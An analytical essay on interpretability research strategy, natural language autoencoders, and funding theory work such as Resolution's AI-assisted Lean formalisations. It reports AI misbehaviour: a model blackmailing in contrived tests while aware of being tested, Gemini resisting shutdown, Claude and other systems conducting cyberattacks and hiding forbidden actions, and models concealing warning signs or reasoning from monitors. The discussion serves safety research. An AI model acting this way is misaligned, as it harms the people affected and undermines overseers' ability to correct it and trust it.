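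This work had all three parts of safety relevance. Anthropic's tests had stopped measuring what they were meant to measure, its auditors needed working tests, and the obvious alternative of writing more realistic ones is difficult because the model can recognise AI-written text. Nanda's team could think of no other method that it expected to do better. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although the field had partly hoped they would provide cleaner directions for this kind of purpose.

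The 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave in real use. Subtracting the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if the vector contained something else and removing that made the model behave worse. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers need to check for it. The team also considers the tests highly contrived.

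The example is also weak support for choosing a task in advance. According to Nanda's team, the work began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. A team whose proxy task was to stop such remarks could therefore have got a perfect score with a vector that revealed nothing. Choosing whichever vector produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because the final blackmail rate would then have reflected how the vector was chosen.

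Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In another project he supervised, the researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a promising direction in the activations. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where even loosely planned work is likely to turn up something. Nanda's team doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages. That seems fair, so a funder shouldn't ask every team for the same amount of planning.

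### The case for understanding first

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of trying to understand networks fully. Gao starts from the premise that a model's behaviour is often not enough to tell what it is doing, for instance whether it is scheming. He compares studying behaviour to fixing a program by making it print a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows each step the program takes, may suddenly discover many wrong assumptions.

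One commenter doubted that anybody could understand a network this well, because a large model contains much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of that in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the person still has to be sure that nothing elsewhere in the network would change the answer. The commenter saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and settling for answers that are merely more reliable than those from simpler methods. Also, when researchers remove one part of a network, later parts may compensate, which makes the removed part look less important than it was. The commenter nevertheless liked most of the ambitious agendas and wanted the field to keep them.

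Gao next assumes that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, but if they only know that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning. Nanda's team replies that it's hard to know which findings will carry over, and that much existing interpretability work doesn't carry over well. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's if they arrive soon. If they arrive later and look different, Gao's argument becomes stronger, and the team accepts that basic research would be more attractive.

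Gao also argues that researchers can measure understanding without a safety task. They can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons. For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures Gao's team could devise, so researchers have to make progress on weaker measures first.

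Researchers have made some progress on the weaker measures. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the comparison favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

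Nanda's team wants people to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, but it would accept a correct prediction about what happens when someone changes part of a network. Gao would also count that prediction as progress, so the two sides are closer on this than they sound. The team's only added condition is that understanding the behaviour in question should matter for safety, which Gao does not require.

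Richard, a commenter on the post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, raised the broadest objection. He argued that nobody can give a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years, they might never have begun.

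In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts lists several interpretability findings that later led to improvements. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Work on causal abstraction improved steering, the discovery of "register tokens" improved image models, and a 2013 method for visualising networks led to a record-setting image classifier. These examples support Richard's point that uses can be hard to foresee. But three of the four made AI systems more capable, and only the work on steering has an obvious use in safety. Another commenter similarly worried that curiosity was the main driver of the AI progress that created the danger.

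Newton and Darwin are also famous because they succeeded, and the example leaves out the curious people whose ideas led nowhere. One reply to Richard was that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. More importantly, Newton could test his theory against the known motions of the planets without naming a use for it. A funder can likewise accept a speculative agenda without a named use and still insist on a result that could prove it wrong.

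Time is a separate reason to ask about uses. Suppose an ambitious agenda needs eight years, and there is a 25% chance that dangerous AI will take longer than that to arrive. To be worth as much as an equally promising project that is sure to finish in time, the agenda would need a result four times as valuable. If the chance were 5%, the result would have to be 20 times as valuable. A fourfold advantage may be plausible if the agenda could reveal scheming that no other method can detect.

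Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks the field already does too much of this because researchers enjoy it. But it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded, so its advice about where the next researcher should go is less certain.

### What proxy tasks reward

A proxy task can also favour shallow methods. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" will do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind approach, calls this the approach's main risk. The more researchers optimise for a proxy, the less closely it is likely to match the goal it stands for. Nanda's team gives the same warning and advises researchers to keep looking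 for ways their proxy could mislead them.

The simplest method can be the right choice today and stop working just when people need it most. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, so anyone who compared methods on that case would have concluded that looking inside the model was unnecessary. A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

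Researchers can allow for this by adding conditions to the task. For example, to imitate a future in which a model's answers are too advanced for people to judge, Nanda's team suggests that investigators could hide the answers from themselves and show them only to a weaker model. A team can also compare its method with reading the model's written reasoning, then repeat the comparison with the reasoning hidden. If the method does better only when the reasoning is hidden, it isn't yet worth using but may be worth developing.

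A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warned that many pragmatic methods find a warning sign and then push the model to produce less of it, which may teach the model to hide the sign instead of improving. Another commenter added that, in the worst case, a model might encrypt its thoughts. A deeper explanation of the model's behavior might let developers correct the cause, and might be harder for the model to evade. These are reasons to think ambitious work could eventually achieve more, but nobody has yet shown either advantage in a large model.

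### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders, a tool that describes activations in words. It became useful without a full theory of how models work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders and similar tools produce complicated outputs that someone still has to interpret.

The new tool uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description, *z*. The reconstructor, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible, on average over many activations:

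*L* = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

If the verbaliser leaves out something important, the reconstructor makes a larger error, so training rewards more informative descriptions. Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, so the researchers begin by training them on summaries written by another Claude model.

The researchers compare the average error, *L*, with *L*₀, the error from always guessing the average activation. If *L*₀ is 1 and *L* is 0.3, the descriptions account for 70% of the variation. The initial training on summaries typically reached 30 to 40%, and the finished tools reached 60 to 80%.

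The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Training on summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from that training, kept the descriptions readable, but they still contain made-up details. If a text refers to a royal dynasty, a description may wrongly state that it mentions a particular king. The themes are usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

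The tool helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 despite these errors. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in another language. The researchers could check those examples directly, so the descriptions only had to be accurate enough to guide the search.

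Whether a model knows it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether their measurements changed as they should. The descriptions mentioned tests more often during tests than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, argues that the tool fails both as an explanation and as a monitor. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that auditors are looking for. This is a strong objection to acting on a description alone, but it matters less when auditors use descriptions as leads and confirm them in some other way.

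Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, describes a method whose output is easier to check. A language model receives a direction and writes text meant to activate that direction strongly. Anyone can run the text through the original model and measure whether it does. In tests with Qwen3.6-27B, the texts matched new activations better than a natural language autoencoder did, and activated 89% of held-out sparse autoencoder features. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the concepts behind steering vectors. The check can confirm that a text activates a direction, but people still have to work out how the text relates to the model's behaviour.

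Natural language autoencoders therefore support the pragmatic side, but checking them relied partly on work from the ambitious side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings partly with attribution graphs, which come from Anthropic's attempt to trace circuits through whole models. Earlier Anthropic work had found that a Claude model plans its rhymes ahead, which gave the researchers a known result to reproduce. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it dropped the planned rhyme about half the time. Someone who counted only the tools that auditors use directly would miss this contribution.

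### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had spent years on foundations. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explained that the team was trying to solve superposition first and described what it hoped to build afterwards. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still working towards reading a network like a computer program. Their paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer model and looked for connections that exist only because many features share too little space. If researchers could identify and remove these connections, the ones that remained might show the circuits the model had actually learned.

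In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focused on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of bad behaviour. He wrote that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

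The team is keeping some basic research on how models think and how what they learn in training generalises. One example of such work is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It averages measurements of how small changes in the activations would affect what comes later. Anthropic reported an improved version in October 2026 that groups similar activations, measures each group separately and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results.

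DeepMind's team had moved away from full reverse engineering partly because they were disappointed by its progress. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda already had the more modest hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other safeguards filled the gaps. Lindsey's reasons were mainly about urgency.

### Starting, narrowing and stopping

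Both teams changed direction after years of work, so neither decision shows that a new agenda must name a use before it starts. The decisions to start, narrow and stop an agenda each require different evidence.

To start, researchers need a plausible connection to some safety problem and an early test that they could fail. They don't yet need to show that they can beat simpler methods. A named use is weak evidence at this stage because anyone can easily write one into a proposal. ARC could say from the beginning that it wanted to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, but it had no clear benchmark until 2025. Timaeus named four applications in 2024 and delivered none of them as proposed. Funders who insist on a named use will mostly get better-worded applications. If they insist on a test instead, they can limit the first grant to what the test costs.

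Narrowing to one use gives up some freedom to explore, but it makes sense when there is a specific task that simple methods can't do well and some sign that the agenda's method can do it better. Sonnet 4.5 provided both. The team should also know who will use the result, because that person can say how many false alarms are acceptable and whether the tool is fast enough. Researchers who narrow before they have this evidence may spend years on a task that is easy to measure but that nobody needs done. Waiting until the theory is finished may mean missing a problem they could already have helped with.

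Stopping an agenda is justified only after a failure that would have been unlikely if the agenda were viable. Suppose a new direction has a 20% chance of being viable. A viable direction shows promising signs within two weeks 60% of the time, and an unviable one does so 10% of the time. After two weeks without signs, the chance that the direction is viable falls to 10%. After another two weeks without signs, it falls to about 5%, assuming the second period is independent of the first. Stopping is then reasonable, because a new idea would probably have a better chance.

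A mathematical agenda may need much longer than two weeks to show promising signs. If a viable agenda shows them within two weeks only 10% of the time, and an unviable one 5% of the time, two weeks without progress lower the chance that the agenda is viable from 20% only to 19%. Stopping then would mean rejecting the agenda for being slow. Nanda's team accepts that work such as designing new architectures needs longer limits. Christiano estimates that ARC may learn within 6 to 12 months whether its main bet has failed. That is a more suitable time limit for this kind of research, as long as ARC says beforehand what failure would look like.

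If a simpler method outperforms an agenda's method on one task, that is a reason to stop using the agenda's method for that task, but a reason to stop the whole agenda only if it depended on outperforming simpler methods at that task. A team may also leave a viable agenda because its members can do more good elsewhere.

Researchers who stop pursuing an agenda should record which obstacles persuaded them, since some may turn out to be smaller than they seemed. Nanda's team listed superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly readable as they are, the first two obstacles matter much less, and ambitious reverse engineering is worth reconsidering. The other two would remain, and a new proposal should explain how it would deal with them.

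## Funding theory when AI can prove theorems

Most mathematical agendas in interpretability have been short of people who could do the mathematics, and AI can now do much of it. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how quickly this changed for formalisation, which means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In April 2026 Armstrong, a mathematician, did not expect to be formalising his own papers by the end of the year. By October he and his collaborators had formalised a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. Funders now have to decide whether this progress makes ambitious theory a better investment.

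### Resolution

The largest bet on theory now that AI can prove theorems is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Three of its founders, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

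Resolution aims to give people good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect it to behave well in situations its developers can't control. The founders doubt that the mostly empirical work at AI companies will provide such reasons. They could come from a better scientific theory of deep learning, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably rare if training runs for long enough on enough data.

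The founders intend to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. This leaves the same gap that singular learning theory (SLT) has between its theorems and the networks people train.

The founders plan to close part of that gap by combining agendas. In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. Someone might prove that honesty is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is useless if training never produces that strategy. A theory of learning such as SLT might predict which strategies training produces. The founders think such combinations are easier to spot inside one organisation. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will share ideas only six times before it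 arrives.

Resolution had at first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to its announcement, Coefficient Giving granted it up to $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this grant its largest for AI safety. It gives two main reasons for making bigger grants faster: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new philanthropic money may follow, which organisations can use well only if they have already had time to hire and plan. Where the funder has "high conviction", it wants to make large grants from the start. The post does not explain how the funder reached its conviction about Resolution. The two reasons support spending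 quickly on AI safety in general, but they don't help decide whether SLT or debate deserves the money.

### From cheap proofs to more long shots

The founders' technical case starts from the problem that AI agents can produce far more research results than people can check, so researchers need a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution argues that theory provides one, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

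Suppose agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. An experiment passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, which leaves 90 true claims and 180 false ones. Researchers then ask for a proof of each remaining claim. They get one for 60% of the true claims and, because some theorems are badly stated, for 1% of the false ones. This leaves 54 true claims and about two false ones, which raises the share of claims that are true from 33% to 97%.

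The second filter also rejected 36 true claims that nobody could prove. ARC developed heuristic arguments because many facts about networks may have no proof that anyone can find. A funder who relies on proofs will therefore favour ideas that are easy to state as theorems, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. The founders accept that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will need experiments to back it up.

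The next premise is that AI makes theory cheap to extend. Take the earlier example of a project that costs 3 and returns 30 if it succeeds, which breaks even at a 10% chance of success. If theory accounts for 2 of the 3 and AI cuts that to 0.2, the project costs 1.2 and breaks even at 4%. Some agendas that were bad bets would become good ones. But even if theory were free, the break-even point would only fall to about 3%, because running the experiments and working out what the results mean would still cost 1.

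The founders conclude that it makes sense to try many long shots at once. If ten independent agendas each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Resolution's agendas are not fully independent, since they all rely on automated research being trustworthy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, in which case each agenda has a 10% chance of success, and that otherwise none can succeed. Each agenda still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 33%. The founders admit that automation may not work in time. They hope that working in one organisation will help with this too, because a team that notices a problem with automation can warn the others.

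Cheaper proofs also don't relieve the shortage of experienced researchers, which Resolution acknowledges its hiring may worsen. People disagree about how much this matters. In May, Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambition, and thanked people whose ambitious work had come to nothing. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he was glad ARC had tried its agenda. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because talented people could have worked on something else and its air of ambition made the research worse. If Shlegeris is right, the token bill for a long shot matters less than its effects on the field.

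### Formalising resolution of singularities

Resolution's first public test of this approach was on resolution of singularities, a theorem that SLT depends on. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that every shape with sharp points or crossings has a smooth replacement, along with a map showing how the two correspond. Watanabe used this result to show that λ, the local learning coefficient, is well behaved.

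A small case shows what the theorem is for. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its loss is (*y*² − *x*³)². The settings with zero loss form a curve with a sharp point where both weights are 0, which makes it hard to see how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks there. Now write *x* = *u*² and *y* = *u*³*v*. The loss becomes

*u*¹²(*v*² − 1)²

and a small area in the old coordinates becomes proportional to *u*⁴ times the area in the new ones. If the loss contains *u*ᵃ and the area contains *u*ᵇ, that coordinate contributes (*b* + 1)/*a*, which here is 5/12. The other factor contributes 1/2. The smallest contribution is λ, so λ is 5/12. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for far more complicated losses, though it can take a lot of work to find them.

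Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution formalised the theorem. A researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans, a short one that people could follow and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps taken from the existing literature. One agent then managed the others, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The AI usage cost an estimated $135,000.

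That is slightly less than the $143,200 that four regrantors gave the founders of Timaeus in 2023 to assess their whole agenda, but it excludes the researcher's time and whatever Resolution spent on the earlier formalisation projects where it learned how to do this. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), the researcher stepped in about 30 times between 4 and 10 September, and the team substantially reorganised the code afterwards.

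Formalizing Hironaka's theorem in Lean lets AI agents build on it and have Lean check the results, though mathematicians had already accepted the theorem for decades. Resolution has used the library to extend parts of SLT. It expects the library to help it understand sampling, the method researchers use to estimate λ, and eventually to help shape what models learn during training. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a much larger library with the same purpose, which has 16 million lines and is based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

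The project therefore supports the premise about cost. It is good evidence that a small team can now formalise difficult background mathematics in days, and some evidence that doing so speeds up further theory. A funder who doubted that SLT's mathematics could be developed quickly enough should now doubt it less.

Formalising singular learning theory (SLT) in Lean provides no evidence about whether the theory describes real networks. The main doubts were whether theorems about unlimited data apply to models with billions of parameters, and whether estimates of λ mean anything in such models. Lean can't settle either, because the answers depend on how networks behave. Ji and colleagues had to take measurements on Pythia-1B to discover that the usual random draws had drifted away from the model they were meant to describe. A flawless proof of Watanabe's theorems would not have revealed the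 problem. EconoTimes notes that Resolution reported no test in which the formalisation made a model safer. It would be unreasonable to expect one from a week's work on foundations, but a funder should ask for one before counting the project as progress on safety.

A larger result in December illustrates the same point. Hironaka's theorem covers ordinary numbers, and proving the equivalent for number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0 had been a famous open problem. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted a 4.5-million-line Lean proof for these systems, sent by someone who wished to remain anonymous. As mathematics, this is a far greater achievement than formalising a known theorem. But a network's weights are ordinary numbers, so Hironaka's theorem already covered the case SLT requires.

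### Choosing what to prove

Bhatt and Kollár compiled the code, which took several days, but they had only glanced at the AI-written explanations of it and could not promise that the explanations matched the proof. This is an extreme case of a common problem. Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example of a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this claim is false, since 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of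 the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Lean would at least stop anyone from proving the false version of Fermat's theorem. A statement that is true but empty is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof. Suppose researchers define a deceptive network so strictly that no network could meet the definition. They could then prove that a certain training method never produces deceptive networks, but the proof wouldn't show that the method prevents deception.

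Established mathematics has some protection against this. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, which is reassuring because mathematicians already knew what the theorem should be. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new definition of deception, or of what it means for a network to represent a goal.

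The founders of Resolution largely agree. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They also cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, which discusses related worries in detail. AI systems make mistakes, which are very hard to catch when only a researcher's taste can reveal them. Resolution's answer is to have experienced people direct the agents and to collect data from which future models might learn that taste, but it has not yet shown that this works.

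This objection seems serious, given the history of the other agendas. Wentworth's work became much easier to judge when he and Lorell defined natural latents, and ARC made faster progress once it decided to compete with sampling. Both steps were choices about what to study. An AI system that could prove any true statement would not have made them unless someone had asked it the right question. It might still have helped indirectly, by quickly showing that earlier definitions were unproductive.

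Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about mathematics as a whole in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They welcome large-scale formalisation but think a rushed effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. An alignment organisation faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because its agents will build on whatever definitions it chooses first, and a bad definition becomes harder to replace with every theorem that uses it.

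### What a theorem is now worth as evidence

A funder used to be able to infer that a team with an unfinished theory probably understood its subject and could take the next step if it produced a precise definition and a difficult theorem within a year. That inference is much weaker now that AI can prove theorems.

*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) shows that a finished formal proof can be weak evidence that the person who produced it understands the mathematics. Traytel works on tools for Isabelle, a system for checking proofs, and calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. As a surprise for a cousin who works in that field, he asked Claude to formalise the main result of one of the cousin's recent papers, then mostly just encouraged it to keep going. After three weeks he had a complete proof, more than 100,000 lines long. Claude was not inventing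 a theory, because the cousin and his co-authors had already done the original mathematics, but the finished code is no evidence of how well Traytel understands it.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a team understands its theory well enough to make progress. The effect of seeing a good theorem depends on how easily other teams could have produced one:

| | Before AI could prove theorems | Now |
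|---|---|---|
| Teams that understand their theory and produce a good theorem | 60% | 95% |
| Teams that don't, but produce one anyway | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that a team understands its theory if it has a theorem | 72% | 34% |
| Chance that it does if it has no theorem | 16% | 10% |

The percentages in the first two rows are invented. A theorem becomes weaker evidence whenever AI raises the second row's percentage by a larger factor than the first row's. In this example, a theorem used to be a strong reason for confidence and now barely matters, while having no theorem has become a slightly worse sign.

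Now that AI can prove theorems, funders should ask for different evidence from a new mathematical agenda. A team can still show that it understands its theory by explaining, without help, why it chose one definition over another and which network would break the theorem's assumptions. It can also predict the result of a measurement that nobody has made yet, as Shai and colleagues did with the fractal. AI also makes experiments cheaper, so a team has less excuse for putting them off.

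### Larger sums and faster decisions

Grantmakers now have less time per dollar to ask these questions. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

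In 2016 Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda before Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. The grant to Resolution is 320 times as large, yet one person reviewing it full-time for all six weeks would have spent only about 240 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because Coefficient Giving had funded Timaeus before and Irving had a long public record. MIRI's case also shows that a long review can end without resolving much.

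Funding research quickly is valuable if there is a real deadline. Suppose a $160 million grant pays for three years of work worth exactly what it costs, and superintelligence will arrive on a fixed date. Another month of review would lose one of the 36 months of work, worth about $4.4 million. If the review had a 5% chance of finding a flaw that let the funder save half the money, it would save $4 million on average, which is not quite enough to justify the delay. A 10% chance would save $8 million on average, which is more than enough. The funder could avoid most of this tradeoff by paying for the first few months immediately and continuing the review while the new organisation hires.

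The conditional part of Resolution's grant could have worked like that. But Resolution says the conditions concern hiring and computing needs, so the extra $52 million depends on whether the organisation grows, not on whether its research succeeds. It is hard to set a good research milestone for a dozen different agendas that are each unlikely to succeed, and proving a theorem would be a bad one now that AI makes theorems easy to prove. A better condition would be that at least one of the agendas correctly predicts something about real networks.

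Resolution also has a small budget for grants to other researchers, so the original funder has to trust the judgement of another group of people. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried in November that the field was returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave money away through many individuals. Young asked people to name the most harmful grants of that period, and a record of those grants would help funders now.

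The money may not last, either. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value, for example 80%, within two years. A commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that the field's main existing donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

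A crash would come at a bad time for a theory organisation. Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its original target if its first projects go well, and long shots that need five years of work could lose their funding after two. Another of Chen's commenters thought losing funding might be fine, because it might be worth much less after a crash. That seems less true of theory. If a crash also slowed AI progress, theory would have more time to mature, but it would still need funding to do so.
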